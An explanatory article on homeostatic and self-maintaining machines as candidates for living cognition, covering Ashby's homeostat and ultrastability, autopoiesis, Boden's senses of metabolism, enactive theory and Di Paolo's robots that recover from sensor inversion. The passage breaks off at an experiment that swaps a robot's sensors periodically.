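# Homeostatic and self-maintaining machines as candidates for living cognition

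## What is a self-maintaining machine, and why might it matter for minds?

A self-maintaining machine is an artificial system that acts to preserve a condition it needs to keep working, such as a charged battery or an intact body. Engineers have built such machines since the 1940s. Some rewire themselves when an internal quantity strays too far, some seek out a charging point or run on food that microbes digest for them, and a few can repair their own bodies. They belong to robotics and to artificial life, the field that studies living things by building systems that resemble them. Philosophers of mind are also interested in them because several theories tie having a mind to keeping oneself alive.

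A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, a robot can regulate its battery's charge by driving back to its charger when the battery runs low, and a bacterium regulates its own internal chemistry. Factories made the thermostat's sensor and switch and the robot's motors and charge-measuring circuit, but the bacterium makes the enzymes, pumps and membrane it uses for regulation. These parts are produced by the same chemistry they regulate, and the bacterium keeps replacing them for as long as it lives.

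### Keeping a quantity within limits

Homeostasis means keeping an internal quantity within limits despite disturbance. For example, when the surrounding water turns acidic, a bacterium pumps protons out through its membrane to keep its interior close to neutral. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word with the human body in mind, and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made it the basis of a theory of adaptive behaviour in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Ashby's first illustration was the glucose in human blood. Below about 0.06 per cent, the tissues are starved of their chief source of energy, and above about 0.18 per cent, other harm occurs. Five activities keep the concentration within these limits. Adrenaline makes the liver release glucose and hunger brings in food when the concentration is too low, while insulin makes the liver take up glucose, muscles and skin absorb it, and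 the kidneys excrete the excess when it is too high.

Hunger differs from the others in that list because it works only if the animal finds something to eat. Ashby did not think this was a difference of principle. A thirsty fish merely swallows, while a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a way down to the river, but both are correcting the water content of their blood. On this view, a bacterium that swims towards sugar and a robot that drives to its charger are both doing the same kind of thing as a bacterium that pumps protons.

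Ashby used the term "essential variable" for a quantity that must stay within limits if the system is to survive. A bacterium's essential variables include the acidity of its interior and its supply of ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy from one process to another. An organism outside these limits faces disintegration or the loss of its identity, as the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006) put it in a lecture course.

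The viability region is the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits. If a bacterium has essential variables x₁ to xₙ, and each xᵢ has a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ, the region is

V = { (x₁, …, xₙ) : aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i }.

In a real cell, the limit on one variable often depends on the values of the others, so V is seldom a simple box. Ashby defined survival exactly, in terms of sets like V, using a mouse as his example. If M₁ to Mₖ are all the states in which the mouse is alive, and C is some dangerous operation on it, then saying that the mouse always survives C means that C(M₁), …, C(Mₖ) are all among those states. Similarly, a bacterium survives a move into saltier water if the move takes it from one point of V to another.

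All of this vocabulary also applies to nonliving things, as Ashby intended. In his gas thermostat, a capsule swells with heat and moves a lever that controls the flow of gas to the flame. When the control setting is changed, the temperature follows it, in his phrase "as if it were a goal". He saw no limit to how complex such goal-seeking could become in a machine without any vital ingredient, and he pointed out that even a pendulum returns to its centre when pushed to either side.

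The thermostat still differs from the bacterium in ways that Ashby's terms can describe. A designer had to connect the lever the right way round, because reversing it would probably drive the temperature further and further from the target. A householder chooses the set point, the temperature the device is to hold. A cold room does the thermostat no harm, so room temperature is a quantity it regulates but not one of its essential variables. The charge of a robot's battery comes closer to being an essential variable, because a robot with a flat battery can no longer do anything, including recharge itself.

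### Making the parts that do the regulating

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that what makes a system alive is autopoiesis, or "self-making", which means that its processes produce the components and the boundary that make those processes possible. A bacterium's metabolism, for example, produces the enzymes that carry it out and the membrane that keeps those enzymes together and separates the cell from the water outside. The philosopher Margaret Boden (1998) explains in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* that Maturana and Varela considered autopoiesis a special case of homeostasis. It preserves the organisation of the whole system, while ordinary homeostasis preserves a single feature such as blood temperature.

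On Maturana and Varela's view, an autopoietic system must make its own boundary. Chemicals that catalyse one another's production in a flask do not qualify, because the reaction did not make the glass that contains it. In a computer model that Milan Zeleny published in 1977, the simulated system does make its boundary. Under about twenty simple rules, catalysts turn substrate into links, and the links join into a closed membrane that traps the catalysts inside and closes again where it breaks. Neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela considered the model alive, because they held that life requires autopoiesis in physical space.

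Operational closure widens the idea from production to dependence of any kind. In an operationally closed network, each process depends on others in the network and enables others in it. *The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012), named after a school of cognitive science that grew out of Maturana and Varela's work, describes how to find such a network. An observer interferes with one process at a time and watches the rest. If the interference makes another process stop, the observer draws an arrow from the first process to the second. Unplugging an air conditioner, for example, stops temperature regulation, whereas turning the thermostat's dial only changes the temperature at which the room settles. A group of processes is operationally closed if every member has at least one arrow from another member and at least one arrow to another member.

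In a bacterium, the membrane and the metabolic reactions depend on each other. The membrane keeps the catalysts from drifting apart, and metabolism supplies the material to repair the membrane. Processes that depend on each other in this way form a closed network, but the network can still depend on things outside it. A plant's processes form a closed network even though the plant needs the sun, which does not depend on the plant.

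This condition alone is too easy to meet. Di Paolo and Thompson mention cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by fixed rules. In a settled grid, each cell keeps its state because its neighbours keep theirs, which already makes a closed loop of dependence. They therefore also require the processes to be precarious, meaning that each would stop without the network that enables it, even with outside support. When a bacterium is broken open, its reactions run down as the catalysts disperse, and its membrane decays because nothing repairs it. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divide precariousness further into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility.

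A bacterium could have all of these properties and still do nothing about a coming food shortage until its reserves ran out. Adaptivity is the further ability to monitor whether one's states are drifting towards the limit of viability and to act to reverse the drift. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), a paper on artificial agency, quotes Di Paolo's formal definition, which concerns states close to the boundary of the viability region, V. The system distinguishes tendencies that approach the boundary from those that recede from it, and turns the first kind into the second, so that no future state reaches the boundary "with an outward velocity". The direction in which states are moving therefore matters as well as their position in V. The standard example is a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient while it still has reserves.

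Sense-making is the enactive term for treating events as good or bad for one's own continued existence. Sugar has no value in itself, but it is food for a bacterium that can live on it. There is some experimental evidence that this is more than a figure of speech. Di Paolo and Thompson cite a 2001 review by Alexandre and Zhulin against the long-held assumption that chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria along chemical gradients, does not depend on the cell's metabolic state. In some species, a chemical that excites the same sensors as a nutrient does not attract the cell if the cell cannot metabolise it. If the metabolism of one attractant is blocked, the bacteria stop swimming towards it but still respond to others. So what attracts these bacteria depends on what they can use as well as what they can detect. These findings do not establish whether such a dependence deserves a word like "sense".

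### The claim about minds

Self-maintaining machines interest philosophers because of the claim that a system can have goals of its own only if it has to keep itself in existence. A thermostat's goal belongs to whoever set the dial. A bacterium, according to this claim, has a goal that nobody gave it. It would soon cease to exist if it stopped acting as it does, so some events are good and others bad from its own point of view. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore call a system cognitive when the norm of its own continued existence and flourishing governs its behaviour. They accept that people also solve abstract problems, but hold that problem solving presupposes this more basic kind of cognition. *The Problem of Meaning* describes the task for engineers as building agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. If the claim is right, a robot that only behaves as though it had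 needs has no goals of its own, however well it behaves.

### Boden's three senses of metabolism

Boden approached the subject through the definition of life, asking whether anything could be alive without metabolism, and in particular whether creatures that exist only inside a computer could be. Her answer (also published in a shorter journal version, Boden 1999) depends on the three senses in which people use the word "metabolism".

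In its weakest sense, the word means that a thing needs energy to exist and to go on existing. This excludes very little. The botanist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which strings of self-copying code compete for computer memory, and he regards its successor as an experiment in creating new forms of life. His creatures pass this test because they stop existing when someone unplugs the computer.

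A stronger sense adds a store of energy that belongs to the individual, which Boden describes as "individual energy packets, used to power the behaviour of the system". The creature receives or collects a finite amount of energy, uses it to act, and dies when it can get or use no more. Elmer and Elsie, the mechanical "tortoises" that Grey Walter described around 1950, meet this standard. They were simple robots that moved about the floor on electric power and stopped every so often to recharge their batteries. Simulated animals with "energy levels" do not qualify, because their packets are only numbers in a program. Boden grants that robots like Elmer and Elsie could count as alive by this standard, but it takes the existence of the body for granted, which no biologist does.

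Biologists normally use "metabolism" in a still stronger sense, to mean "the use, and budgeting, of energy for bodily maintenance as well as behaviour". An organism has to synthesise the molecules it is made of, store surplus energy, convert the store back when needed, and get rid of the waste, all while its structure tends towards disorder. A machine that plugs into the mains or carries a battery falls far short of this. Boden concluded that the robots of her day, although they consumed real energy, did not strictly have bodies, because a body in her sense is something that a metabolism creates and maintains. She allowed that a future artefact with its own chemistry, perhaps an exotic one, could really be alive.

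Metabolism in this full sense is close to autopoiesis, but not identical. For Boden, a frozen spore whose metabolism has stopped may still be alive if its metabolism could restart, while Maturana and Varela equate any loss of autopoiesis with death. They disagreed more over minds. Maturana and Varela held that living is itself a process of cognition, in oak trees and amoebae as much as in people, but Boden thought it "unnecessary and confusing" to use the word "cognition" so broadly. One can therefore use her three senses of metabolism to rank machines by how close they are to being alive without accepting that the highest-ranked machine would have a mind.

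### Four questions for any machine

Boden's distinctions concern what a machine uses its energy for, and Ashby's concern what it holds steady. Together with the enactive conditions, they give four questions to ask about any machine said to maintain itself.

| | Thermostat | Robot with a charger | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it regulate? | The temperature of a room | The charge of its battery | Its own internal chemistry |
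| Who fixed the limits? | The householder, by turning the dial | The designer, by choosing the charge at which the robot turns back | Nobody: they follow from what its own processes can withstand |
| What happens to it if regulation fails? | Nothing: only the room gets cold | It stops, and works again once someone recharges it | It dies and its parts decay |
| Does it produce the parts that regulate? | No | No | Yes |

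Some of these answers are less clear-cut than they look in a table. The robot's designer chose the level of charge at which it heads for home, but the motors and batteries determine the level at which the motors fail. So even a simple robot has one limit set by its designer and another set by its physical make-up, and we have to ask which of the two its behaviour tracks.

A machine that does well on one question does not always do well on the others. Zeleny's simulated membrane makes and repairs its own boundary, but it has no energy store of its own and no physical body to lose. Grey Walter's tortoises ran on real batteries that could run out, but they never made any of their own parts.

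## How did Ashby's homeostat work, and what did it show?

A thermostat works only if someone has connected its lever the right way round. Ashby wanted to know how a machine could find the right connection for itself, because he thought animals do something like this when they learn. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or dab at it with a paw. Later it settles where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. Its genes do not specify this behaviour in detail, so its nervous system must change, with no designer to make sure the change is for the better.

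Ashby's homeostat worked by ultrastability, in which a system regains stability by changing its own wiring or parameters whenever an essential variable leaves its limits. He completed the machine in March 1948, according to *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015). The British Library (2016) describes it as bulky, somewhat baroque and made of military surplus parts. It stood in Barnwood House, the mental hospital at Gloucester where Ashby directed research. Time's *The Thinking Machine* likened it to four storage batteries set in a square, and reported Ashby's opinion that it really thought, at least in the sense that it acted on its own. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby makes the smaller claim that the machine is "an objective and independent test of the reasoning" behind ultrastability.

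### Inside one unit

The homeostat has four identical units. Each has a magnet on top that swings on a pivot, and the unit has to keep the angle between the magnet and its central position within limits.

The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water. Electrodes at the ends of the trough set up a voltage that changes steadily from one end to the other, so the wire's voltage depends on where the magnet points. This voltage controls how much current passes through a triode valve. Ashby adjusted the circuit so that the unit sends out no current while the magnet is at the centre. When the magnet swings to one side, the unit sends out a current that grows stronger the further the magnet swings. A swing to the other side reverses the current's direction.

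Each unit sends its current to the other three and back to itself, so four coils act on each magnet. Together, the coils exert a twisting force proportional to the sum of their currents, with opposite currents cancelling. Before reaching a coil, each current passes through a commutator, which sets its direction, and a potentiometer, which sets how much of it gets through. These two settings can be combined into one positive or negative number for how strongly a unit pushes another unit or itself, which makes sixteen numbers for the four units.

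An operator can set these numbers by hand or let a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions, set them. Each unit has one uniselector, and each position connects a different set of components, whose values Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby printed this figure but noted that not all the settings differ. *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, a doctoral thesis (Williams, 2006), also gives it.

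When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, its unit's output becomes strong enough to close a relay, which moves that unit's uniselector to its next position. The uniselector keeps stepping for as long as the magnet stays that far out, but a separate device limits it to one step every two or three seconds.

### A fast loop and a slow one

Let xᵢ be the angle of magnet i, and let aᵢₖ be the number that says how strongly unit k pushes unit i. Ashby's equation, in the form that Battle gives for n units, is

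d²xᵢ/dt² = h(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ) − j(dxᵢ/dt).

The constant h scales the push of the coils, and j stands for the drag of the water. The machine needs this drag, because with j = 0 no choice of settings would bring the magnets to rest. If the drag is heavy compared with the magnets' inertia, and one measures time in suitable units, the equation reduces to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ.

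This equation describes the fast loop. When a magnet moves, its output current changes and moves the other magnets, whose currents then act back on the first. For some values of aᵢₖ, these effects die away and all the magnets return to the centre after a push, but for others the effects build up and the magnets move away from the centre faster and faster.

The slow loop changes the numbers themselves. It acts only when a magnet passes 45°, and it moves the switch to the next setting regardless of why the old one failed. If the new setting also leads to a runaway, the switch moves again. It stops when a setting brings the magnets back and keeps them away from the relay. Ashby compared the process to natural selection because bad settings cause their own replacement, so the machine can keep a good setting without having to recognise it.

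Ashby illustrated the difference from ordinary stability with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll became large it would try other connections until one levelled the plane, provided the plane survived the trials. Ashby also saw an advantage in having less to specify. To make a linear system of a thousand variables stable, a designer must get at least a thousand settings right, but making it ultrastable takes about six general rules, such as where the limits lie. He thought that genes, which are too few to specify every connection in a brain, could specify these rules.

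### What the machine did

In the simplest demonstration, a single unit fed its output back to itself. When Ashby reversed the connection, the magnet swung away from its central position, and the first new setting happened to bring it back. When he reversed the connection a second time, the machine went through three settings that failed before it reached one that brought the magnet back.

The experiment with two units shows more, and a little algebra explains it. Two linked magnets follow the equations

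dx₁/dt = ax₁ + bx₂
dx₂/dt = cx₁ + dx₂.

They return to the centre after any push exactly when the trace, a + d, is negative and the determinant, ad − bc, is positive. Suppose a = d = −1, b = 2 and c = −2. The trace is −2 and the determinant is 1 + 4 = 5, so the pair is stable. If someone reverses the effect of magnet 1 on magnet 2, c becomes +2, the determinant falls to 1 − 4 = −3, and the magnets move away from the centre. If b then changes from 2 to −2, the determinant is 5 again. Stability here depends on b and c only through their product, so a second reversal can restore the stability lost in the first.

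When Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 of the homeostat by hand, unit 1's uniselector reached a stable setting on its first attempt. With the new setting, an upward movement of magnet 2 pushed magnet 1 down instead of up. With three units in a ring, a reversal at one connection again led to a reversal at another. Ashby compared this with an operation in which Marina cut the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball inwards and outwards and reattached them the wrong way round. After the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together.

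Ashby also tested the machine with complications he had not thought of while building it. In one test he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so they could only move together. The machine became unstable and went through several settings until it reached a stable one. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again. The new setting had depended on the fibre, although nobody had given the machine any information about it. This is probably the most impressive demonstration, because Ashby could not have prepared the solution in advance.

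Ashby also put the homeostat through a kind of training. He pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 moved the same way, he "punished" the machine by forcing magnet 3 to an extreme position, which set the uniselectors moving. After two punishments, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, and it kept doing so in later tests. In another experiment, he kept switching one connection back and forth, and the machine discarded settings until it reached one that was stable with the connection in either position.

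Ashby argued that animals learn by the same process. His first example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the zoologist H. S. Jennings had studied. When Jennings let a cloud of carmine grains drift on to it, the animal bent aside, then briefly reversed the beat of its cilia, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. It kept changing its behaviour for as long as the irritation lasted, as a homeostat does. The resemblance is loose because *Stentor* usually went through its reactions in the same order, with the most drastic last, while the homeostat's settings follow no such order.

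*Design for a Brain* goes further and argues that organisms must be ultrastable. If a determinate system behaves regularly in one way today and regularly in another way tomorrow, something inside it must have changed value. That is hard to deny, but it establishes only that animals contain variables that change in steps. To conclude that animals are ultrastable, Ashby also had to assume that they learn by trial and error, and he defined each new trial as "not specially related to the preceding, nor better than it, but only different". The argument therefore does not cover an animal whose successive attempts improve.

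### Why a large homeostat would never settle

Ashby acknowledged the homeostat's failures, but he counted some of them in its favour because animals fail in the same circumstances. The homeostat cannot cope with an environment that turns lethal without warning, but neither can a mouse that a cat has stalked. Other failures counted against it. The homeostat is either adapted or not, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. It also usually loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to a second, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

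The most serious difficulty was the time needed to find a stable setting. If the values a, b, c and d for two linked magnets are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero, then ad and bc have the same distribution, so the determinant, ad − bc, is positive in half of all draws. Changing the sign of all four numbers reverses the sign of the trace but leaves the determinant unchanged, so half of the draws with a positive determinant also have a negative trace. The probability of a stable draw is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which matches the figure in *Design for a Brain* for two variables, and finding one takes four draws on average.

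If there are ten such pairs that do not affect one another, and one failure makes all of them draw again, all ten have to succeed in the same draw. The chance of this is (1/4)¹⁰, so the average wait is 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 draws, or about 36 days at one draw every three seconds. If each pair instead keeps a stable setting once it has found one, even when other pairs fail, the chance that all ten are stable after t rounds is (1 − (3/4)ᵗ)¹⁰. The average wait is then about eleven rounds, or just over half a minute, even though each pair's chance of success per draw is still 1/4.

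Ashby made the same argument with a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any one second. For N variables, each with chance p, the average wait is 1/pᴺ seconds if all must become stable at once, and N/p seconds if each can start only after the previous one is stable. If they all start together and each stays stable once it becomes so, he estimated the wait at about 1/p seconds.

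| | Ten pairs, each with a 1/4 chance per draw | A thousand variables, each with a 1/2 chance per second |
|---|---|---|
| All must succeed at once | 1,048,576 draws | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | 40 draws | 2,000 seconds |
| All searching at the same time, each keeping its success | About 11 rounds | About 11 seconds |

The book gives the two shorter waits for a thousand variables as about 8 minutes and about half a second. Both are too low (2,000 seconds is 33 minutes, and the whole system has to wait for its slowest variable), but correcting them doesn't change the argument. Ashby pointed out that a crystal forms because each molecule can join on its own, and that it could never form if all its billions of molecules had to fall into place at the same moment.

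A single homeostat faces similar odds if it has to find one setting that suits many environments. Suppose a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find a setting that suits one. It would then take about a minute and a half to find a setting that suits three environments, and 3.2 billion centuries to find one that suits twenty.

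In a real homeostat every magnet affects every other, so its variables do not come in separate pairs. Ashby could not calculate the chance of stability for large systems of this kind, so he made up tables of coefficients from random whole numbers between −9 and 9 and tested them one at a time. He concluded that we should assume a large system put together at random is unstable unless there is evidence otherwise. If human beings were magnified homeostats, they "would wait for ever" for one setting that gave them all their adult abilities at once.

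Ashby's remedy was to let adaptation happen in parts. Parts that search separately can succeed one by one, and the whole keeps its earlier successes while it works on new ones. He found some support in Parker's experiment on a sea anemone. Parker fed the animal from one side of its mouth with scraps of meat and of filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials it accepted only the meat, but when Parker moved to the other side, it took the paper again and had to relearn.

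Complete separation would not work either, because an animal has to coordinate its actions. Ashby gave the example of a learner driver who swerves towards the pavement whenever he tries to change gear. The driver needs to make gear-changing independent of steering, but not of the clutch. The later chapters of the book therefore deal with systems whose parts affect one another only at some times. Ashby was still working on the proof four years later. The index to *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (Ashby, 1956) records that he had proved that learning parts must be separated, using a better argument than the one in the book.

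### Later homeostats

Williams simulated homeostats on a computer to find out what affects their chances of settling. Each unit added up the outputs of all the units, weighted by the strengths of its connections, and converted the sum into its own output using a transfer function shaped like a bent line. When a unit's output left a target range, the unit randomly redrew its connection strengths in one version of the simulation and its transfer function in the other.

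In simulations of a thousand machines of each type, almost all of those that could redraw the bent line settled within about 30 steps. In the other version, some units never settled because their lines did not pass through the target range for any input, so changing the connections could not help. Ultrastability therefore does not guarantee success. A solution must exist among the settings the machine can change, and in these simulations the designer decided which settings those were.

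Larger networks were less likely to settle as a whole, as Ashby's argument would suggest, and a wider target range made settling much easier. Less obviously, when units could redraw their lines, an individual unit was slightly more likely to be within its limits in a large network than in a small one, because each of its many inputs mattered less. Williams also repeatedly disturbed one unit of a four-unit machine. At first it often left its range and drew new numbers, but it eventually found settings that withstood the disturbances.

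Ashby had imagined a homeostat that could move about and look for light, and Battle built one. Two homeostat units drove the two wheels of a small robot, and four photocells measured the direction and brightness of a lamp. If the brightness fell below a minimum, or a motor reached its limit, the robot drew new weights. It checked every three seconds, and Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted a full minute. The two units had no direct connection, so each could affect the other only by moving the robot.

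The robot found many stable settings. With many of them it spun on the spot, since staying in one place is often the easiest way to keep the brightness constant. Battle was more interested in a setting that made it circle the lamp in reverse, once every 6.7 seconds, without ever falling below the minimum. It helped that only four of the robot's weights could change, and that whenever it strayed too far from the lamp, a separate routine returned it to a preset distance before it tried again. Ezequiel Di Paolo and others have also applied the principle on a smaller scale, to single artificial neurons in a robot's controller.

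### Does the homeostat make life look passive?

A robot that spins on the spot satisfies every condition its designer set, yet it hardly seems to be pursuing anything. The philosopher Stefano Franchi raised a more general version of this worry in *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* (2013), which also explores a mobile homeostat that can move in only one dimension. He proposed that Ashby's work leads to a view of living things as passive, "sleeping" machines that are heteronomous, or governed from outside. This view would conflict with those of the philosopher Hans Jonas and Varela, who saw organisms as autonomous.

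The machine's behaviour makes this conclusion understandable. A homeostat whose magnets are all at the centre stays as it is until something disturbs it. In Ashby's experiments, the operator disturbed the machine, and it adjusted and came to rest again.

Matthew Egbert argued in a commentary, *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive*, that an organism is not passive when its essential variables are steady. A bacterium in acidic water, for example, has to keep pumping protons out to hold its interior steady. Ashby had written in the preface to his book that stability would mean little in an inert system, but that in one as active as the brain it implies self-preservation through complex behaviour.

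This reply works better as a defence of Ashby's theory than of his machine. The homeostat also uses power while its magnets are still, but the power comes from a supply that the magnets cannot affect at any angle. In a bacterium, by contrast, one of the regulated quantities is the supply of ATP that powers the regulation. Franchi's description therefore fits the homeostat fairly well, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it also fits organisms.

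Egbert also argues that Ashby built the homeostat to study adaptivity, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it. He thinks Ashby's work on adaptivity neither conflicts with modern ideas of biological autonomy nor directly supports them, and he recommends studying where the two properties meet. Ashby's book supports this reading, because in it he asks how behaviour comes to keep the essential variables within limits and takes for granted that the species already has such variables. If this is right, the homeostat's success is not evidence that a machine has begun to acquire goals of its own.

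### The four questions

The homeostat regulates the angles of four magnets. Ashby set the limits on those angles when he chose the relay and the circuit that closes it at about 45°. Unlike a thermostat, the homeostat itself selects the settings that keep the magnets within those limits. However, it does not make any of its parts, and it can select only from the 390,625 combinations already on its switches. Some theorists have asked whether autopoiesis is itself a kind of ultrastability, but Ashby's machine is not an example of a system that is both autopoietic and ultrastable.

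If regulation fails, a magnet stays out to one side and the uniselector keeps stepping. Williams says that a homeostatic system undergoes "organisation death" when it changes its parameters, because it does not survive in its current form. The term fits the old pattern of connections, but the four units are unharmed and immediately try another pattern, which a dead bacterium cannot do.

The homeostat also falls short of adaptivity as enactive theorists define it. Its relay responds to how far out the magnet is but not to which way it is moving, so the machine can discard a good setting while the magnet is already on its way back. Ashby knew that this made the timing of the trials important, so he made the switch wait two or three seconds between steps.

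Ashby had himself stressed that an organism needs two sets of limits, the outer ones beyond which it dies and the inner ones at which its behaviour starts to change. He described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. Heat could injure her, but it did not make her move away. The homeostat has the opposite defect, because it starts to change its behaviour when a magnet reaches 45°, but no greater angle would harm the machine.

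## Does keeping neurons in range help a robot recover from disruption?

In 1897 the psychologist George Stratton spent eight days wearing goggles that rotated his view by 180 degrees. *Visual adaptation*, a survey of such experiments, reports that his hands and eyes worked together badly at first, and he found manual tasks easier without looking. By the last two days, the conflict between hand and eye had largely gone. Other volunteers later spent up to 27 days wearing prisms that swapped left and right but not up and down. Normally, a reflex keeps the view steady by turning the eyes left when the head turns right. With the prisms on, this reflex almost disappeared in the first week, then returned in the opposite direction over the following weeks.

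The psychologist J. G. Taylor carried out similar experiments with spectacles and in 1962 explained the results using Ashby's theory of ultrastability. On this account, the spectacles make familiar actions go wrong, and the failures push something outside its limits in the nervous system, which then changes its connections until the actions work again. One of Taylor's subjects wore the spectacles only some of the time and learned to cope both with and without them.

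In the late 1990s the neuroscientist Gina Turrigiano and her colleagues observed that neurons keep their firing rates within bounds by strengthening or weakening their incoming connections. If a robot's artificial neurons did the same, they might also restore its behaviour after a disruption, even though each neuron regulates only its own firing rate.

### Eight neurons and a lamp

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo tried this on a simulated robot. The robot has a round body with a motor and a light sensor on each side. Eight neurons connect the sensors to the motors, and every neuron connects to every other. Its task is phototaxis, or moving towards light. A lamp comes on somewhere in an empty arena, and the robot has to approach it and stay close until, after a while, another lamp replaces it elsewhere.

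Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (2010), followed Di Paolo's method as closely as they could and set out the equations. Each neuron i has an activity yᵢ, which changes according to

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + Iᵢ.

Here wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, Iᵢ is the input from the light sensors, and τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. Without any input, the activity decays to zero. The neuron's output is its firing rate,

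zᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(yᵢ + bᵢ)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The bias bᵢ shifts the level of activity at which the neuron fires at half its maximum rate.

A neuron is in range while yᵢ + bᵢ lies between −2 and 2, which corresponds to a firing rate between about 0.12 and 0.88. As long as it stays there, its incoming connections keep their strengths. Once it fires too fast or too slowly, they start to change by one of four rules:

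Δwⱼᵢ = δ ηⱼᵢ pᵢ zⱼ zᵢ
Δwⱼᵢ = δ ηⱼᵢ pᵢ (zⱼ − z°ⱼᵢ) zᵢ
Δwⱼᵢ = δ ηⱼᵢ pᵢ (zᵢ − z°ⱼᵢ) zⱼ
Δwⱼᵢ = 0

The factor pᵢ serves the same function as the relay in Ashby's homeostat. It is zero while neuron i is in range and positive or negative outside it. The rate ηⱼᵢ can also be positive or negative, and δ slows the change as a connection nears the strength limits of −8 and 8. The threshold z°ⱼᵢ rises linearly from 0 at a connection strength of −8 to 1 at a strength of 8.

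Suppose neuron i is out of range and one of its incoming connections has strength 4 and follows the second rule, so the threshold is 0.75. The bracket is positive if the neuron at the other end fires at 0.9 and negative if it fires at 0.5, so the connection changes in opposite directions in the two cases. The rule uses only quantities available at the two ends of the connection. None of the four rules refers to the lamp or to whether the robot is getting closer to it.

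Di Paolo used artificial evolution to choose the rules and numbers. A program tests a population of robots, copies the most successful with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. He scored the robots on how well they approached a long series of lamps and how well their neurons stayed in range while they did so. The sensors were always the right way round during evolution.

### Swapping the sensors

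Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. A simplified example shows why this is so disruptive. If light on the left sensor speeds up a robot's right-hand motor, the robot turns towards a lamp on its left. After the swap, the same lamp speeds up the left-hand motor and the robot turns away.

Di Paolo's robots also fled from the light at first. In most cases, some neurons then went out of range and their connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached the lamps again. Recovery took roughly 10 to 100 times as long as a single act such as approaching a lamp. They also eventually recovered when Di Paolo drastically changed the strength of their sensors or motors instead of swapping the sensors.

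Evolution had never tested any of these robots with its sensors reversed, so it could not have selected them for recovering from the swap.

### Why stability brought the behaviour back

During evolution, the neurons stayed in range as the robot approached lamps because of both its connections and the light reaching its sensors. A robot that flees receives a different pattern of light. If this pattern drives a neuron out of range, the connections change, which changes how the robot moves and therefore what its sensors receive. The connections stop changing only when the robot's movements produce a pattern that keeps its neurons in range. Approaching the lamp is likely to produce one, because evolution selected neurons that stay in range during an approach.

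For the robot to recover, fleeing the lamp must push at least one neuron out of range. If every neuron stays in range, the connections will not change and the robot will go on fleeing. It must also be hard for the neurons to stay in range under reversed vision unless the robot approaches the lamp. Otherwise, the connections may settle while the robot is doing something else. Evolution under normal vision makes both conditions more likely but guarantees neither, and in a minority of cases reversing vision did not drive the neurons in Di Paolo's robots out of range.

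Di Paolo himself pointed out several faults in the model. One was that an evolved rule pushes each connection in a particular direction instead of changing it at random, so some of the credit for finding a good setting may belong to evolution. Ashby's stepping switch, by contrast, moved to its next setting regardless of what had gone wrong. Di Paolo was also dissatisfied with the task because a robot alone with a lamp can do little more than approach it, avoid it, circle it or stay where it is. If fleeing is unstable, a controller that changes until it is stable has a fair chance of ending up with phototaxis. The chance would be much lower for a robot with hundreds of possible behaviours.

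A more basic objection is that evolution linked staying in range to approaching light only because Di Paolo's score rewarded both at once. If he had rewarded robots for fleeing from lamps and staying in range, the same mechanism would presumably have restored fleeing after the swap. Light does not charge the robot's battery or keep its neurons running, and a neuron that leaves its range comes to no harm. A neuron's activity is therefore an essential variable only by analogy.

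A bacterium has an interest in sugar because the processes that keep it alive use sugar. Evolution also shaped the bacterium's behaviour, so a history of selection cannot by itself disqualify the robot. But the bacterium needs sugar regardless of how it evolved, while nothing in the robot's present make-up makes it need light.

In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) later placed the model within a theory that uses operational closure to explain what makes a cognitive system a single system. The paper revisits and extends the experiments on distorted vision. The robot's neurons affect one another's chances of staying in range, but they are not precarious, because the computer keeps calculating every neuron's activity whatever the others do. The paper also considers whether habits could form autonomous identities beyond that of the organism.

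### One network for both kinds of vision

Santos and colleagues modelled their experiment on Taylor's subject who wore spectacles part-time. They reduced the controller to three neurons and swapped the sensors every 250 seconds over a lifetime of 15,000 seconds, which gave thirty periods of normal vision and thirty of reversed vision.

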